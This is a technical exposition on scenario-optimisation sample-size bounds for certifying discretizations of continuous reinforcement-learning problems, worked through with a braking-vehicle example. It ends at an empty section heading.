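### How many scenarios are enough

The engineer can search numerically for the smallest N that brings the sum down to β. There is also a simpler sufficient size. Let X be the number of times an event of probability ε occurs in N trials. Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on such counts, gives

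P(X < d) ≤ exp( −(Nε − d)² / (2Nε) ) if Nε > d

Expanding the square shows that the exponent is at most d − Nε/2. The probability is therefore at most β whenever

N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d )

For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this formula gives 40 × (13.82 + 10), or 953 scenarios. The exact sum gives only 643, but the simpler formula is still used, for example in *From Global to Local* (2026), a paper on verifying learned reachability.

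Higher confidence requires few extra scenarios, since making β a thousand times smaller adds only 276 to the 953. Reducing ε requires many more. With β = 10⁻⁵ and d = 10, Campi and Garatti calculate that N rises from 581 at ε = 0.05 to 2,942 at ε = 0.01 and 29,513 at ε = 0.001. Each additional decision variable adds 2/ε scenarios in the simpler formula, or 40 at ε = 0.05.

Some problems about continuous MDPs do have the convex form. The optimal value function solves a linear program with one constraint for every state and action, so the program has infinitely many constraints. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses this program to infer an unknown cost function from an expert's behaviour. It writes the unknown functions as weighted sums of fixed features, which leaves finitely many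 variables, and samples the constraints. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) applies scenario theory to systems with partly unknown dynamics to compute barrier functions, which bound the probability of leaving a safe region.

Choosing cells is rarely a convex problem, because the number of cells is a whole number and a boundary halfway between two acceptable boundaries may not be acceptable.

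### Choosing from a finite list

If the engineer writes down K candidate discretizations before the draw, a shorter argument works without convexity. Call a candidate bad if its violation probability exceeds ε. A bad candidate passes all N scenarios with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^{−εN}. There are at most K bad candidates, so the probability that any of them passes is at most K e^{−εN}. This is no more than β if

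N ≥ (1/ε) ( ln K + ln(1/β) )

For K = 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs 100 × (6.91 + 13.82), or 2,073 scenarios. With a million candidates, the requirement rises only to 2,764.

The result also holds simultaneously for every candidate that passes, so the engineer can choose the one with the fewest cells or the one easiest to implement, and can stop the search at any point. If no candidate passes, there is no certificate.

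The list can be enormous, because nobody has to write it out. Suppose the engineer starts from a fine grid and decides whether to keep each of its 1,000 internal boundaries. Then K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln K is about 693. The formula requires 70,697 scenarios, which is manageable in a simulator but not in road tests. The number of free yes-or-no decisions therefore plays much the same role as d in the convex theorem.

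### Discarding scenarios

A few unusual scenarios can force a very fine grid on the whole design. The engineer may prefer to ignore them, since the chance constraint permits some violations anyway. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the convex theorem to solutions found after removing part of the sample. In the form that Geng and Xie give, the engineer may discard any k of the N scenarios if

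C(k+d−1, k) × Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β

The engineer must set k from N, ε and β, without using the results, but is free to choose which k scenarios to discard. The factor in front of the sum accounts for this choice. For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, discarding 10 scenarios raises the required sample from 643 to about 1,290. Finding the best 10 to discard is a hard combinatorial problem, but the bound also holds for a quick approximate choice.

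With a finite list, the engineer can accept any candidate that fails in at most k scenarios. The condition becomes K × P(X ≤ k) ≤ β, where X counts how often an event of probability ε occurs in N trials. In the example with 1,000 candidates, allowing up to 10 failures takes about 4,350 scenarios.

### Bounds computed after the solution is known

The convex theorem charges for all d variables even if only a few scenarios determined the solution. A newer family of results, called "wait and judge", counts those scenarios afterwards. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for scenario problems, define the complexity k of a solution as the size of the smallest set of scenarios that reproduces it and cannot shrink further. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is then at most ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

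C(N,k) t^{N−k} = (β/N) Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i,k) t^{i−k}

With 643 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 3.8 per cent for a solution determined by three scenarios and 5.9 per cent for one determined by ten. The second figure is slightly worse than the 5 per cent that the convex theorem guarantees in advance for d = 10. The gain is much larger for designs with many variables. If a design has 1,000 variables but only 20 of 2,000 scenarios determine it, the bound is 2.8 per cent. Guaranteeing the same ε in advance with the simple formula would take about 72,000 scenarios.

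This way of counting also works without convexity. In non-convex problems, Helly's theorem no longer limits the number of support constraints, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) contains a counterexample with no upper limit. For example, an engineer might choose from a list of grids numbered by increasing cost, where each scenario rules out exactly one grid. If 20 scenarios rule out grids 1 to 20, the solution is grid 21. All 20 scenarios are support constraints, because removing any one of them makes a lower-cost grid available, even though the problem has only one decision variable, the position in the list.

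Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) proposed judging such solutions by their observed complexity, and included decision rules that do not optimise anything. Garatti, in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, showed that the main wait-and-judge results for convex problems remain valid without convexity. The rule that turns scenarios into a design must still meet three conditions, which Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, state as follows:

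- The order of the scenarios makes no difference.
- Adding scenarios that the design already satisfies leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that the design violates changes it.

Many learning methods fail the second condition. For instance, a neural network that proposes cell boundaries usually shifts them slightly with each additional training example, even if it already handled that example well.

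According to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025), the computation needed to find the complexity typically grows exponentially with N, and the resulting bound is still conservative. An overestimate of the complexity k is safe, however, because ε(k) increases with k. The engineer can go through the scenarios one at a time, solve the problem again without each, and leave out any whose removal does not change the solution. The number of scenarios left is a valid k, and finding it takes N further solutions.

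Carè and colleagues use the same data to certify properties that were not used in the design. The engineer adds to k the number of other scenarios in which the finished design lacks the extra property. If 20 of 2,000 scenarios determine a grid and the grid exceeds a stricter error allowance in 30 others, then k = 50, and the grid exceeds that allowance in at most 5 per cent of new cases, again with β = 10⁻⁶.

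All of this saves data, which is important when each scenario is a flight test or a patient. With a fast simulator, testing the finished design on a fresh sample is simpler and often gives a better bound. This test is valid however the engineer arrived at the design, because the design is fixed before the new sample is drawn. With β = 10⁻⁶, ε is at most 0.7 per cent if 2,000 fresh scenarios produce no violations, and at most 1.7 per cent if they produce ten.

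### Feasible, but how far from the best?

None of these bounds limits the objective value of the certified design, so a grid can meet the chance constraint with ten times as many cells as necessary. In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2015) established a probabilistic link between the sampled optimum and the true optimum.

Geng and Xie describe a way to use more sampling to find a lower bound on the size of the optimal grid. Let θ* be the smallest grid that meets the constraint with ε = 0.01. It satisfies 100 random scenarios with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, and when it does, the optimum for those scenarios has no more cells than θ*. If the engineer solves 31 separate problems with 100 new scenarios each, the probability that all 31 optima have more cells than θ* is at most 0.634³¹, which is below 10⁻⁶. The smallest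 of the 31 therefore gives a lower bound on the size of θ*, except with that small probability. If it has 800 cells and the certified grid has 1,000, the certified grid is at most 200 cells larger than θ*. The method requires the exact optimum each time, which is easy to find in a list of 1,000 candidates but can be impractical to find for a large non-convex problem.

Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter (2025), in *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization*, obtain both guarantees from one construction. They divide the possible values of ξ into m sets and use the samples only to estimate the probability of each set. The optimiser then selects some of the sets and enforces the constraint for every ξ in them. There are 2^m possible selections, so a counting argument like the one for finite lists shows that all their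 estimated probabilities are accurate to within ρ if

N ≥ ( m ln 2 + ln(1/β) ) / (2ρ²)

If the selected sets contain at least a fraction 1 − ε + ρ of the samples, the design meets the chance constraint. The same estimates give an interval that contains the optimal cost of the original problem.

The formula does not depend on the number of decision variables, but it requires many scenarios because it depends on the square of ρ. With m = 20, ρ = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires 138,393. The engineer must also prove that the constraint holds throughout a set, which for a discretization means using a Lipschitz constant or something equivalent. This brings back part of the difficulty that sampling was supposed to avoid.

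### Conditions on the samples

All of these results assume that the scenarios are independent, which successive states of one run are not. Suppose an engineer takes 460 states from 23 runs of 20 steps each, and that the discretization error depends on the road surface, so that either every state in a run breaks the constraint or none does. If 1 per cent of runs break the constraint, the probability that all 460 states satisfy it is 0.99²³, or 79 per cent. If the 460 states were independent, the probability would be 1 per cent. The engineer can restore independence by taking one state from each run or by treating each whole run as a single scenario.

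The scenarios and the new cases must also come from the same fixed distribution. The engineer doesn't need to know this distribution, and Calafiore and Campi note that it may reflect how much each case matters to the engineer rather than how often it occurs. If the engineer samples states uniformly, ε measures a share of the state space rather than a share of operating time. The assumption fails if the states come from runs of the learned policy, because changing the grid changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. It also fails if the simulator does not match the real vehicle.

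The condition that engineers are most likely to break without noticing concerns reuse. Suppose an engineer checks a discretization on 459 scenarios, sees a violation, tries another discretization on the same scenarios, and stops at the first clean result. Each candidate breaks the constraint in just over 1 per cent of cases, and the candidates fail in unrelated cases. A single candidate passes with probability of about 0.0099. The probability that at least one of 100 passes is

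1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The certificate would state 99 per cent confidence, but this procedure approves a bad discretization 63 per cent of the time. If the engineer had listed the 100 candidates in advance, the finite-list formula would have required 922 scenarios, about twice as many.

Reusing scenarios does more damage when the engineer looks at which ones failed. If a grid breaks the constraint in 10 per cent of cases, about 46 of the 459 scenarios fail. Suppose the engineer then puts a tiny new cell around each failing state. The revised grid is certain to pass all 459 scenarios, but it still fails in almost 10 per cent of new cases because the new cells cover almost none of the state space. The after-the-fact bound also corrects for this by counting the 46 failing scenarios, which determine the revised grid. With k = 46 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 16 per cent.

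The count must include every choice that depended on the scenarios, such as the scaling of the coordinates, the error allowance, or the decision to draw a new sample after a disappointing one. Few engineers could list all these choices after months of work. A final test on fresh scenarios makes the list unnecessary, provided that the engineer counts the final tests. An engineer who expects to run up to ten, each on new scenarios, can assign each test a tenth of β, which adds about 230 scenarios per test at ε = 0.01.

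## Choosing the discretization by chance-constrained optimisation

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Spaces Through Discretization* presents a two-stage method for model-free learning in continuous state and time. The first stage solves an optimisation problem with probabilistic constraints to produce a bucketing function that, with high confidence, bounds the discretization error on the continuous environment. The second stage runs a PAC-MDP algorithm on the resulting finite MDP.

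The programme below has the same structure but is only an illustration. Its error measure, objective and numbers are not Prashant and Easwaran's.

### From a family of grids to a certificate

The engineer starts by describing the possible grids with a parameter θ, which can list the positions of the boundaries or record which boundaries of a fine grid to keep. Trapasso and colleagues avoid manual gridding with SimHash, which cuts the state space with random planes and puts two states in the same cell if they lie on the same side of every plane. Here θ is the set of planes, and an engineer can draw a thousand such sets in advance as candidates.

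The natural objective is to minimise the number of cells. Prashant and Easwaran, in their paper on local approximation, compare seven model-free algorithms, and for each, the bound on the required experience grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. They tested several of these algorithms on a simulated lunar landing with 50 to 2,000 states. The lander has six continuous state variables and two yes-or-no variables for its legs, so 2,000 cells allow fewer than three intervals per continuous variable, and the placement of the cells matters a great deal. The tests measured how fast each algorithm approached the optimal values of the finite problem and did not measure the discretization error.

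The engineer must also decide how much of the total value error α to spend on discretization. Suppose discretization may use α_d and learning the rest, α_l. In k dimensions, the number of cells typically grows as 1/α_d^k. The experience that Prashant and Easwaran's own algorithm needs per cell grows as 1/α_l³, apart from logarithms. The product of the two is smallest when

α_d = α × k/(k + 3)

Discretization should get a quarter of the allowed error when the state has one dimension and two thirds when it has six, because narrower cells require much more computation in six dimensions.

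Next comes the error itself. Take two states x and y in the same cell. Their discretization error is the largest difference between their optimal action values, and the engineer requires it to be at most an allowance b with high probability:

P[ max_a |Q*(x,a) − Q*(y,a)| ≤ b ] ≥ 1 − ε

The scenario results require a distribution that is the same for every candidate, but if we sample the pair of states (x,y) by drawing y from the same cell as x, the distribution depends on the grid. One solution is to draw a state x and a number u between 0 and 1, and let y be the point a fraction u of the way across the cell containing x. (In several dimensions, u has one component for each.) The scenario ξ is then (x,u), and its distribution does not depend on θ.

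This requires a simulator that can start from any state. An engineer who has only recorded states must rely on pairs that happen to share a cell, which is one pair in a thousand if there are 1,000 equally likely cells. A 1 per cent error rate among those pairs is then a 0.001 per cent error rate among all pairs, which takes about a thousand times as many scenarios to certify. Pairing every recorded state with every other does not help much, because pairs that share a state are not independent.

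The engineer now draws N scenarios and looks for the grid with the fewest cells that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the list of candidate grids is finite, the formula from the previous section gives N.

### Six cells for the braking vehicle

The vehicle from the first section has a one-dimensional state, its distance to the wall, and its optimal action values are easy to calculate:

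| Distance to the wall (metres) | Value of driving on | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −10 | −6 |
| 10 to 20 | −4.40 | −6 |
| 20 to 25 | −2.96 | −6 |
| 25 to 30 | −2.96 | 0 |
| 30 to 35 | −1.66 | 0 |
| 35 to 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 to 55 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 55 to 65 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 65 to 75 | 3.44 | 0 |
| 75 to 85 | 4.10 | 0 |
| 85 to 95 | 4.69 | 0 |
| 95 to 100 | 5.22 | 0 |

Let the allowance b be 1.5 and draw x uniformly from the 100 metres of road. Only three single steps in the table exceed 1.5. The entry for driving on changes by 5.6 at 10 metres and by 2.66 at 35 metres, and the entry for braking changes by 6 at 25 metres.

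Suppose first that the engineer considers only uniform grids with up to 50 cells. With ε = 0.01, only the grids with 20 and 40 cells meet the chance constraint, because only their boundaries fall at all three places. The 25-cell grid is finer than the 20-cell grid, but it breaks the constraint in 5 per cent of cases. A solver that adds or removes one cell at a time would find no improvement to guide it between 20 and 40 cells.

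A better list contains every grid whose boundaries are multiples of 5 metres. There are 19 possible internal boundaries and therefore 2¹⁹ = 524,288 grids. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the finite-list formula requires

N ≥ 100 × (13.17 + 13.82), or 2,699 scenarios

Checking every grid against every scenario takes about 1.4 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The smallest grids that satisfy the constraint have six cells, and one has boundaries at 10, 25, 35, 55 and 85 metres. Every grid on the list with fewer cells breaks the constraint in at least 5 per cent of cases, so it has practically no chance of satisfying it in all 2,699 scenarios.

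The certificate for the six cells is that, with confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁶, if one position is drawn uniformly from the road and a second uniformly from the cell containing the first, their optimal action values differ by more than 1.5 with probability at most 1 per cent.

If the training runs visit all positions equally often, the learner brakes between 25 and 35 metres and drives on beyond that. Its values for the six cells are wrong by at most about 1.15. The certificate alone gives a much weaker guarantee, because an error within cells can recur at every step. Even if no pair exceeded the allowance, the worst-case error would be 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, about as wide as the whole range of values. Guaranteeing a small value error therefore requires a much smaller b.

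The engineer must compare the values of each action separately, not just the best value at each state. In a cell from 25 to 45 metres, the best value is 0 in the nearer half and 1 in the farther half, a small enough difference for the cell to look acceptable. But the value of driving on rises from −2.96 to 1 within that cell. If more than about 70 per cent of the training visits to the cell fall beyond 35 metres, the learned values favour driving on throughout the cell. The vehicle then drives past the last point at which it could have stopped.

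### The time step as part of the choice

A candidate can also include the time step between decisions. This multiplies the length of the list by the number of time steps considered, but adds only a few scenarios if the list is finite.

However, comparing two states in one cell cannot measure the error from a long time step. The engineer simulates both states with the same step, so a step that is too long for the vehicle degrades both results equally, and their difference may stay small. The engineer needs a separate bound for this error, such as those of Bayraktar and Kara.

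A short time step lengthens training for a different reason. The learner discounts less per step, so it has to look further ahead. In the comparison by Prashant and Easwaran, the bound for Delayed Q-learning grows as 1/(α⁴(1 − γ)⁸), ignoring logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1. Halving the time step roughly halves 1 − γ, which multiplies the bound by 256. It also halves the reward the vehicle can earn per step. Once the engineer rescales the rewards to the same range, the same value error corresponds to a tolerance α twice as large, which divides the bound by 16. The learner then needs about 16 times as many steps, or eight times as much driving, on an unchanged grid.

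### An error that nobody can observe

The braking example used the optimal action values, Q*. An engineer with a real problem does not have Q*, and would not need to learn a policy if they did.

Other uses of sampled constraints avoid this difficulty. In a 2026 paper on the safety of finished policies, Prashant and Easwaran label each sampled trajectory 1 if it is safe and −1 if it breaks a safety rule. The rule can cover the whole trajectory, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed, and anyone with a recording of the trajectory can check it. An engineer cannot measure the discretization error from a recording, because the error compares what would happen after each action under a policy that nobody has yet found. The engineer therefore has to replace the error with something measurable.

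One replacement test compares two states in the same cell over a single step. Every action must give nearly the same reward in both states and lead to the same cell from both. If this holds for every pair in every cell, with rewards exactly equal, all states in a cell have the same optimal values, so the test can be used without knowing Q*.

This requires a finer grid. In the braking example, the rewards alone require boundaries at 10 and 25 metres. Driving on brings the vehicle 10 metres closer, so a boundary at 10 metres requires one at 20, which requires one at 30, and so on. The boundary at 25 metres likewise requires boundaries at 35, 45 and so on. The grid therefore has 18 cells instead of six. Beyond 35 metres, most of the extra boundaries separate positions where the vehicle should do the same thing.

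The engineer could relax the test to allow the two next states to lie in different cells if they are close together. But the effect of a small distance depends on how steep the value function is, so the relaxed test would again need a Lipschitz constant, which the braking vehicle does not have.

Another replacement is to simulate. The engineer starts a run, or rollout, from each of the two states, takes the action in question, follows some policy afterwards and compares the discounted rewards. Each rollout has to stop at some point. In the paper on local approximation, Prashant and Easwaran show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after T steps changes a value by at most e if

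T ≥ ln( e(1 − γ) ) / ln γ

With e = 0.01, this takes 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 steps at γ = 0.99.

The choice of rollout policy is a greater problem than the rollout length. Suppose the engineer uses the policy learned from the original two cells, which drives on beyond 20 metres and brakes otherwise. Driving on from 32 metres takes the vehicle to 22 and then 12 metres, where it brakes too late. Driving on from 38 metres takes it to 28 and then 18 metres, where it also brakes too late. The discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 6 = −2.96 in both cases, and braking at once earns 0 in both. The rollouts therefore do not distinguish the two positions, although the optimal value of driving on is −1.66 at 32 metres and 1 at 38. The policy is bad because it was learned from a bad grid, so its rollouts do not reveal the boundary that would improve the grid.

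Alternately improving the grid and the policy may solve this in practice. But each new policy changes the error the engineer measures, so a certificate from an earlier round does not cover the final grid.

If the environment is random, the engineer must also average many rollouts. With 2,699 pairs of states and two actions, there are 10,796 averages to estimate. If discounted rewards lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, implies that about 476,000 rollouts per average keep all of them within 0.05 of their true values, except with probability at most 10⁻⁶. At 66 steps per rollout and a million steps per second, simulating one candidate grid takes almost four days. The engineer must then subtract 0.1 from the allowance to cover the remaining noise, and add 10⁻⁶ to β.

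The upper and lower Q-tables of Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud involve neither noise nor the choice of a policy. The gap between a cell's two entries bounds its discretization error, so an engineer could minimise the number of cells while keeping the gap below a set limit.

However, this test fails badly for the six cells of the braking vehicle. A vehicle that drives on from a position between 10 and 25 metres may reach another position in the same cell. The upper table therefore allows for a vehicle that stays in this cell forever and earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The gap for driving on there is 14.4, almost as large as the difference of 15.2 between the highest and lowest values in the example. The tables also require the engineer to know every cell the vehicle can reach in one step.

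### What a single random transition can reveal

The one-step test becomes harder to apply when the same action can have different results. Suppose the next state lies in one of two cells. If x and y both lead to each cell with probability 0.5, their transition laws are identical, but one sampled transition from each will disagree half of the time. If x instead leads to the first cell with probability 0.9 and y is unchanged, the laws differ, but the sampled transitions still agree with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The rate of agreement therefore cannot distinguish these two cases, however many pairs the engineer collects.

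A simulator can repeat the transition from the same state. With ten possible next cells, about 4,150 repetitions are enough to estimate their probabilities with a total absolute error below 0.1, except with probability 10⁻⁶. If the values of the cells span a range of 10, this error can still change the expected next value by up to 0.5. Each pair of sampled state and action needs its own repetitions.

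Recorded flights or patient histories cannot supply repeated transitions from the same state, because a continuous state hardly ever occurs twice. Pooling the transitions of neighbouring states as a single sample would assume that these states have the same transition distribution, which is what the test is meant to check.

In a simulator, it takes less computation to run both states with the same random numbers, so that both vehicles meet the same gust of wind. In the first coin-like case above, both would move to the same cell every time. The average distance between the two next states under shared noise is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance between their transition laws, so the comparison is conservative. It can greatly overestimate the Wasserstein distance if the simulator uses its random numbers differently at the two states.

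The engineer can make the noise part of the scenario and draw it once for each pair. The violation probability then applies to combinations of pair and noise, so it guarantees less about the pairs themselves. If at most 1 per cent of the combinations violate the constraint, up to 10 per cent of the pairs may each violate it for 10 per cent of the noise values. To guarantee that no more than 1 per cent of the pairs fail for more than 1 per cent of the noise values, the engineer has to certify ε = 0.0001, which takes a hundred times as many scenarios as ε = 0.01.

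### Kazemi's growth bound for every state

Kazemi Mehrabadi (2023), in *Data-Driven Approaches for Formal Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, samples only how far apart neighbouring trajectories move, which avoids using the optimal value. The method is for systems with unknown dynamics whose only randomness is a bounded disturbance. Time is continuous, but the controller holds each input constant for a fixed period.

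The finite model is a set of rectangular cells, and it contains a transition from one cell to another if any state in the first could reach the second. To find these transitions, the engineer simulates one run from the centre c of each cell, which ends at a point c′. A growth bound then limits how far from c′ a run can end if it starts elsewhere in the cell. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), a paper on the same method, uses a linear form with separate coefficients for each cell and input:

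|x′ − c′| ≤ θ₁ |x − c| + θ₂

The inequality applies to each coordinate. With n state dimensions, θ₁ is an n × n matrix and θ₂ has n entries, so there are n² + n variables. Suppose a one-dimensional cell has width 1, θ₁ is 0.9, θ₂ is 0.01, and the run from the centre ends at 7.2. All other runs from the cell then end between 6.74 and 7.66, and the finite model needs transitions to the cells that overlap this interval.

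The engineer wants the smallest bound that holds for every starting state in the cell and every disturbance. Finding it is a convex problem with infinitely many constraints, which Kazemi Mehrabadi replaces with sampled runs. This programme takes the cells as input, and a separate refinement scheme adapts them. Prashant and Easwaran's method instead solves for the cells.

The scenario theorem guarantees only that the growth bound holds for all but a fraction ε of cases. To extend the guarantee to every case, the engineer requires each sampled run to satisfy the inequality with a margin μ. Suppose the resulting bound still fails at some starting state x₀, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two sides of the inequality. Then every state within a distance μ/L of x₀ violates the stricter constraint imposed on the samples. If these states together have probability greater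 than ε, this contradicts the scenario theorem, so no such x₀ exists.

The required ε shrinks quickly with the dimension. If x₀ lies in a corner of a three-dimensional cell with side 1, sampling is uniform and μ/L = 0.1, the states near x₀ fill 0.1³, or one thousandth, of the cell. With ε = 0.001, 12 variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula for convex problems gives about 52,000 runs. If the engineer must also sample a three-dimensional disturbance, ε falls to 10⁻⁶ and the number of runs rises to about 52 million.

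These numbers are for one cell and one input. A grid of 1,000 cells with ten inputs has 10,000 growth bounds, and all must be correct at once. If each bound gets a ten-thousandth of β, the runs needed per bound rise from 52,000 to about 70,000, or about 700 million in total.

Kamoutsi and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their sampled programme and find the same exponential dependence, in their case on the number of state and action dimensions. They mention that a penalty that sets many optimisation variables to zero could reduce the number of samples. In the example above, such a penalty could lower the 12 but not the exponent 3.

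Kazemi Mehrabadi contrasts the result with an earlier sampled abstraction by Devonport and colleagues, which may be wrong on a small part of the state space. An abstraction built from the growth bound is correct everywhere with confidence 1 − β. In a simulated three-area power grid, a controller built on such an abstraction kept the frequencies out of the forbidden range after a rise in load. Without control, the frequency fell below 59.1 hertz, which violated the requirement.

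The guarantee for every state depends on L, which the engineer has to estimate. Kazemi Mehrabadi does this with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest slopes in a sample to the true maximum. This is better than taking the steepest sampled slope, but it cannot detect a steep region that contains no samples. The confidence 1 − β does not account for the chance that the estimate is too low. If the true L in the three-dimensional example is twice the estimate, the states near a corner fill only one eighth of the assumed volume, and the argument no longer rules out a failure there. The engineer then has to rely on the ordinary scenario certificate, which does not depend on L and still limits violations to one thousandth of the cell.

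An example by Wooding and colleagues shows how much the two guarantees can differ. For a deterministic system with three state coordinates, they computed a growth bound with a margin of 0.067 and β = 10⁻⁶, and the certified violation probability was at most 1.03 per cent. If the samples were uniform over one cell, extending this result to every state would require a corner's neighbourhood to span 22 per cent of the cell's width. The margin would cover that distance only if the constraint changed by no more than about 0.31 over the whole width.

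A growth bound also identifies the cells that the vehicle can reach in one step, which the Q-tables were missing. With this information, the lower table for the braking vehicle's six cells guarantees a value of at least 0 between 25 and 35 metres, 1 up to 55 metres, 1.9 up to 85 metres and 2.71 beyond that. The table's policy brakes in the first of these cells and drives on in the others, as it should. The guarantee does not require knowing the optimal values, but the engineer must still establish the lowest reward in each cell.

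The margin μ can lower these guaranteed values. Driving on from exactly 35 metres brings the vehicle to 25 metres, the last point at which it can stop. Even a tiny margin extends the possible next positions to just below 25 metres, so the lower table must be computed as if a collision follows. Its policy then brakes everywhere between 25 and 55 metres, and the guaranteed values from 35 metres upwards fall to 0, 1 and 1.9. Moving the boundary from 35 to 36 metres allows a margin of up to a metre and restores the earlier values.

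## From a certified discretization to a guarantee on the learned policy

A certificate for the cells covers only the discretization error. To bound how badly the learned policy can perform, the engineer has to combine that error with the learning error. If the bound on the discretization error holds at every state, the two errors add. But a sampled certificate allows the bound to fail in a fraction ε of cases, and a policy may visit those cases much more often than they occur in the samples.

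### When the bound holds at every state

Let r̄(c,a) and T̄(c′|c,a) be the rewards and transition probabilities of the finite MDP, and let T(c′|s,a) be the probability that action a takes the real system from state s into cell c′. For a state s in cell c, the one-step error is

D(s,a) = | r(s,a) − r̄(c,a) + γ Σ_{c′} [ T(c′|s,a) − T̄(c′|c,a) ] V̄(c′) |

where V̄ is a value function of the finite MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this section, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

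Suppose D(s,a) ≤ b for every state and action, and let π be a policy that takes the same action throughout each cell. The gap between its real value and its value in the finite MDP is at most the error of the current step plus γ times the expected gap at the next state. Unfolding this step by step gives

|V^π(s) − V̄^π(h(s))| ≤ E[ D(s₀,a₀) + γD(s₁,a₁) + γ²D(s₂,a₂) + … ] ≤ b/(1 − γ)

The optimal values of the two problems differ by at most b/(1 − γ) as well. If the learned policy is within α_l of optimal in the finite MDP, the errors add up to

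V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2b/(1 − γ) + α_l

Starre and colleagues prove a more explicit version. If the rewards of two states in a cell differ by at most η_R, and their probabilities of moving to any given cell differ by at most η_T, the discretization part of the loss is at most

2η_R/(1 − γ) + 2γη_T S/(1 − γ)²

with S cells. The factor S is there because tiny differences in the probability of reaching each cell can add up. With 1,000 cells and γ = 0.9, keeping the transition part below 0.1 requires η_T below 6 × 10⁻⁷.

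The failure probabilities add too. The combined guarantee can fail only if the certificate is wrong (probability at most β) or the learner misses its accuracy on the chosen grid (probability at most δ), so it fails with probability at most β + δ, even if the two events are dependent. The learner needs fresh data, however. If it trains on the scenarios used to select the grid, the proof behind δ no longer applies, because the grid already fits those scenarios unusually well.

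### When the bound fails on a small set of states

Let B be the set of states where the one-step error exceeds b, and suppose that a state drawn from the sampling distribution falls in B with probability at most ε. Inside B, the reward can be wrong by up to 1 and the discounted next value by up to γ/(1 − γ), so the one-step error can reach 1/(1 − γ).

How much this matters depends on how often the policy enters B. Let M be a number such that, at every step, the policy is at most M times as likely as the sampling distribution to be in any given set of states. The probability of being in B at step t is then at most Mε, and the extra value error is at most

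Σ_t γ^t × Mε × 1/(1 − γ) = Mε/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the extra error is 100. No value can exceed 100 at that discount factor, so the guarantee is vacuous, even though the policy's state distribution matches the sampling distribution exactly. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁴ lowers the extra error to 1, or 1 per cent of the range.

The same formula holds if the random case is a pair of states from the same cell, as in the previous section, provided the engineer draws the second state according to the weights that define the finite MDP.

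The loss against the optimum contains this term twice, once for the learned policy's visits and once for the optimal policy's. The loss is also an average over random starting states. A single fixed starting state has probability zero under a continuous sampling distribution, so no finite M covers it, and the engineer has to check that state separately.

Small values of ε require many scenarios. With γ = 0.99 and M = 10, limiting the extra error to 0.1 requires ε = 10⁻⁶. For a list of 1,000 candidate grids and β = 10⁻⁶, the finite-list formula then gives 20.7 million scenarios, which is feasible in a simulator but not in flight tests.

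If a single visit to B could be fatal, the engineer will care more about the probability of meeting such a state at all. Adding up the probabilities over H steps gives at most

HMε

With H = 100 and M = 1, this is 1 for ε = 0.01 and 1 per cent for ε = 10⁻⁴.

The braking vehicle shows that the bound can be almost exact. Suppose it starts at a random distance between 35 and 100 metres and never brakes. It must pass through the stretch where it should have braked. That stretch is a tenth of the road, so ε = 0.1 if the engineer samples the road uniformly. The starting positions fill 65 of the 100 metres, so M is 100/65, or 1.54. The vehicle may land in the stretch on any of seven steps, so the bound is 7 × 1.54 × 0.1 = 1.08, compared with a true probability of 1.

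### The certificate comes before the policy

The engineer cannot know M when issuing the certificate, because M depends on the learned policy. Finding that policy requires a grid, and the certificate justifies the grid. Steier describes the same difficulty in learning from fixed datasets, where a "concentrability coefficient" measures how well the data cover the states that the target policy visits. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

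A good controller often has a large M. Suppose an autopilot keeps each of six state coordinates within one tenth of its range. It then stays within a millionth of the state space, so M is at least a million if the engineer sampled uniformly. A certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ would hold even if every state the autopilot visits violated the bound.

Random disturbances can limit M for all policies at once, but a system without noise has no such limit. If the probability density of the next state is at most M times the sampling density, no policy can exceed M after the first step. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate and uniform sampling of a unit cube, the peak density is about 40 per coordinate, which gives M ≈ 1,600 in two dimensions and 4 × 10⁹ in six.

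The engineer could also wait until the policy is finished, run it, and draw new states from those runs, which makes M equal to 1 for the learned policy. But by then it is simpler to estimate the policy's value by averaging its rewards. At γ = 0.99, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average over about 69,000 independent runs overstates the policy's expected value by at most 1, except with probability 10⁻⁶. The discretization certificate is then useful only for showing how close the policy is to the optimum, and that comparison depends on which states the unknown optimal policy visits.

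### Cells do not behave like states

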